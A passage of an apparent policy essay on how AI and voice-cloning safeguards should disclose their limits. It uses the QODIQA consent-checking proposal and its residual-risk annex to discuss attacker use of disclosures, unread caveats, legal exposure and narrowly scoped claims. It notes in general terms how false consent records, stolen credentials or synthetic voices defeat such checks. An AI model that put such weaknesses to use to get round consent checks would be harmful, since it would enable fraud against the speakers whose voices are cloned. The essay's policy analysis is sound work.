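QODIQA is a self-published proposal for checking consent each time somebody uses an AI system. Before a request reaches the model, software compares it with a machine-readable record of what a person has agreed to, then permits or denies it. The software denies any request that has no valid record.

The proposal's unusually candid *Residual Risk and Assumption Disclosure Annex* states that the system "does not prevent harm that occurs within consented scope" (QODIQA, 2026). If the record permits somebody to use a voice in adverts, the system would approve a request to use it in a fraudulent advert, because it doesn't read the content of the requests it permits.

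The annex lists twelve assumptions and explains what happens if each one fails. One is that the consent records reflect what people agreed to. If somebody enters a false record, the software will still enforce it, and an audit will confirm that it did. Another is that the people running the infrastructure don't sabotage the checks. A dishonest deployer could violate both, so the proposal offers little protection against bad-faith deployment, but a reader can work that out from the annex.

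No company appears to have adopted QODIQA. The annex lists one person, Bogdan Duţescu, as its contact, and QODIQA describes its sample software as "not a production system". The annex is therefore useful as a model of how to state limits, but it provides no evidence that the consent checks work or that a company with sales targets would publish anything so frank.

### Would candour help attackers?

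If a standard lists the harms a safeguard doesn't prevent, criminals can learn where the safeguard is weak. This hardly matters for a consent checkbox, because anyone who sees the box can work out that it doesn't detect lies. Honest customers and the speakers whose voices could be misused are the most likely to be mistaken about what it prevents.

Some details would help an attacker, such as the exact score at which a voice match passes or how a tester got through. A company can disclose that customers using synthetic voices may pass the check, without explaining how they do it. The AI Security Institute suggests sharing the full justification with relevant outsiders for review and possibly publishing a redacted version. Because the public has to trust the reviewers about whatever is redacted, a company should redact methods and settings but still publish the kinds of harm that remain.

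### Does anyone read the caveats?

Many people won't read a scope statement. Claude Code users seem to approve many permission prompts without reading them, and a table of assumptions is less urgent than a prompt. Even the people behind a standard can overlook its limits. QODIQA's brief for executives describes the risk of unauthorised action as "eliminated", although the annex explains how a stolen credential or a false record would defeat the check. The brief has a section on limitations, but an executive who stops at the list of benefits won't see it.

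The best remedy is to put the main limit in the claim itself. "Asks customers to confirm that they have permission" doesn't need the long footnote that "prevents unauthorised voice cloning" would need and few people would read. A standards body could require companies to use the approved short claim in adverts and on certificates. QODIQA's rules go some way towards this by requiring anyone who cites conformance to a regulator to reproduce or reference the annex.

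Longer statements can also become a formality. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision. An expiry date helps only if somebody has to act when it arrives, for example by withdrawing the claim until the company repeats the tests.

### Could an honest statement be used in court?

A company's lawyers might object that a list of residual harms shows the company knew about them and didn't fix them. The annex asserts that disclosure reduces legal exposure, but cites no law or case to support this.

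The complaint against Speechify suggests that saying plainly that nobody checks consent could help or hurt the company's defense. Such a statement would weaken the argument that the script and the tick box deceived customers, but not the argument that unchecked cloning is unfair to the speakers. It might even help to prove that the company understood the danger.

This gives companies a reason to stay vague, especially if their competitors do. A standard that required the same disclosures from every company would remove part of the disadvantage of being specific. A company could also reduce its exposure by fixing the problem.

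### Can a narrow claim hide a large gap?

A company can mislead people with a true scope statement by choosing a scope that leaves out most of the danger. Suppose 95% of a service's clones are quick ones that need only a ticked box. The company could publish excellent test results for the other 5% and never mention the rest. More careful wording can't solve this, because the statement is already accurate.

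A standard could also require a company to state what share of the product's use its claim covers, which here would be 5%. The company could then have to list the main foreseeable harms from the whole product and mark each as covered, not covered, or covered in another existing document, which it would name. Under these rules, RobotCorp would have to mark human malice as "not covered", and it couldn't publish a figure for the total risk until somebody had assessed the risk from malice.

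People outside the company should draw up the list of harms, because a company that chooses its own list can leave out the awkward ones. For voice cloning, they could include people whose voices have been stolen and bank staff who deal with the resulting fraud. They would probably ask about quick clones first.
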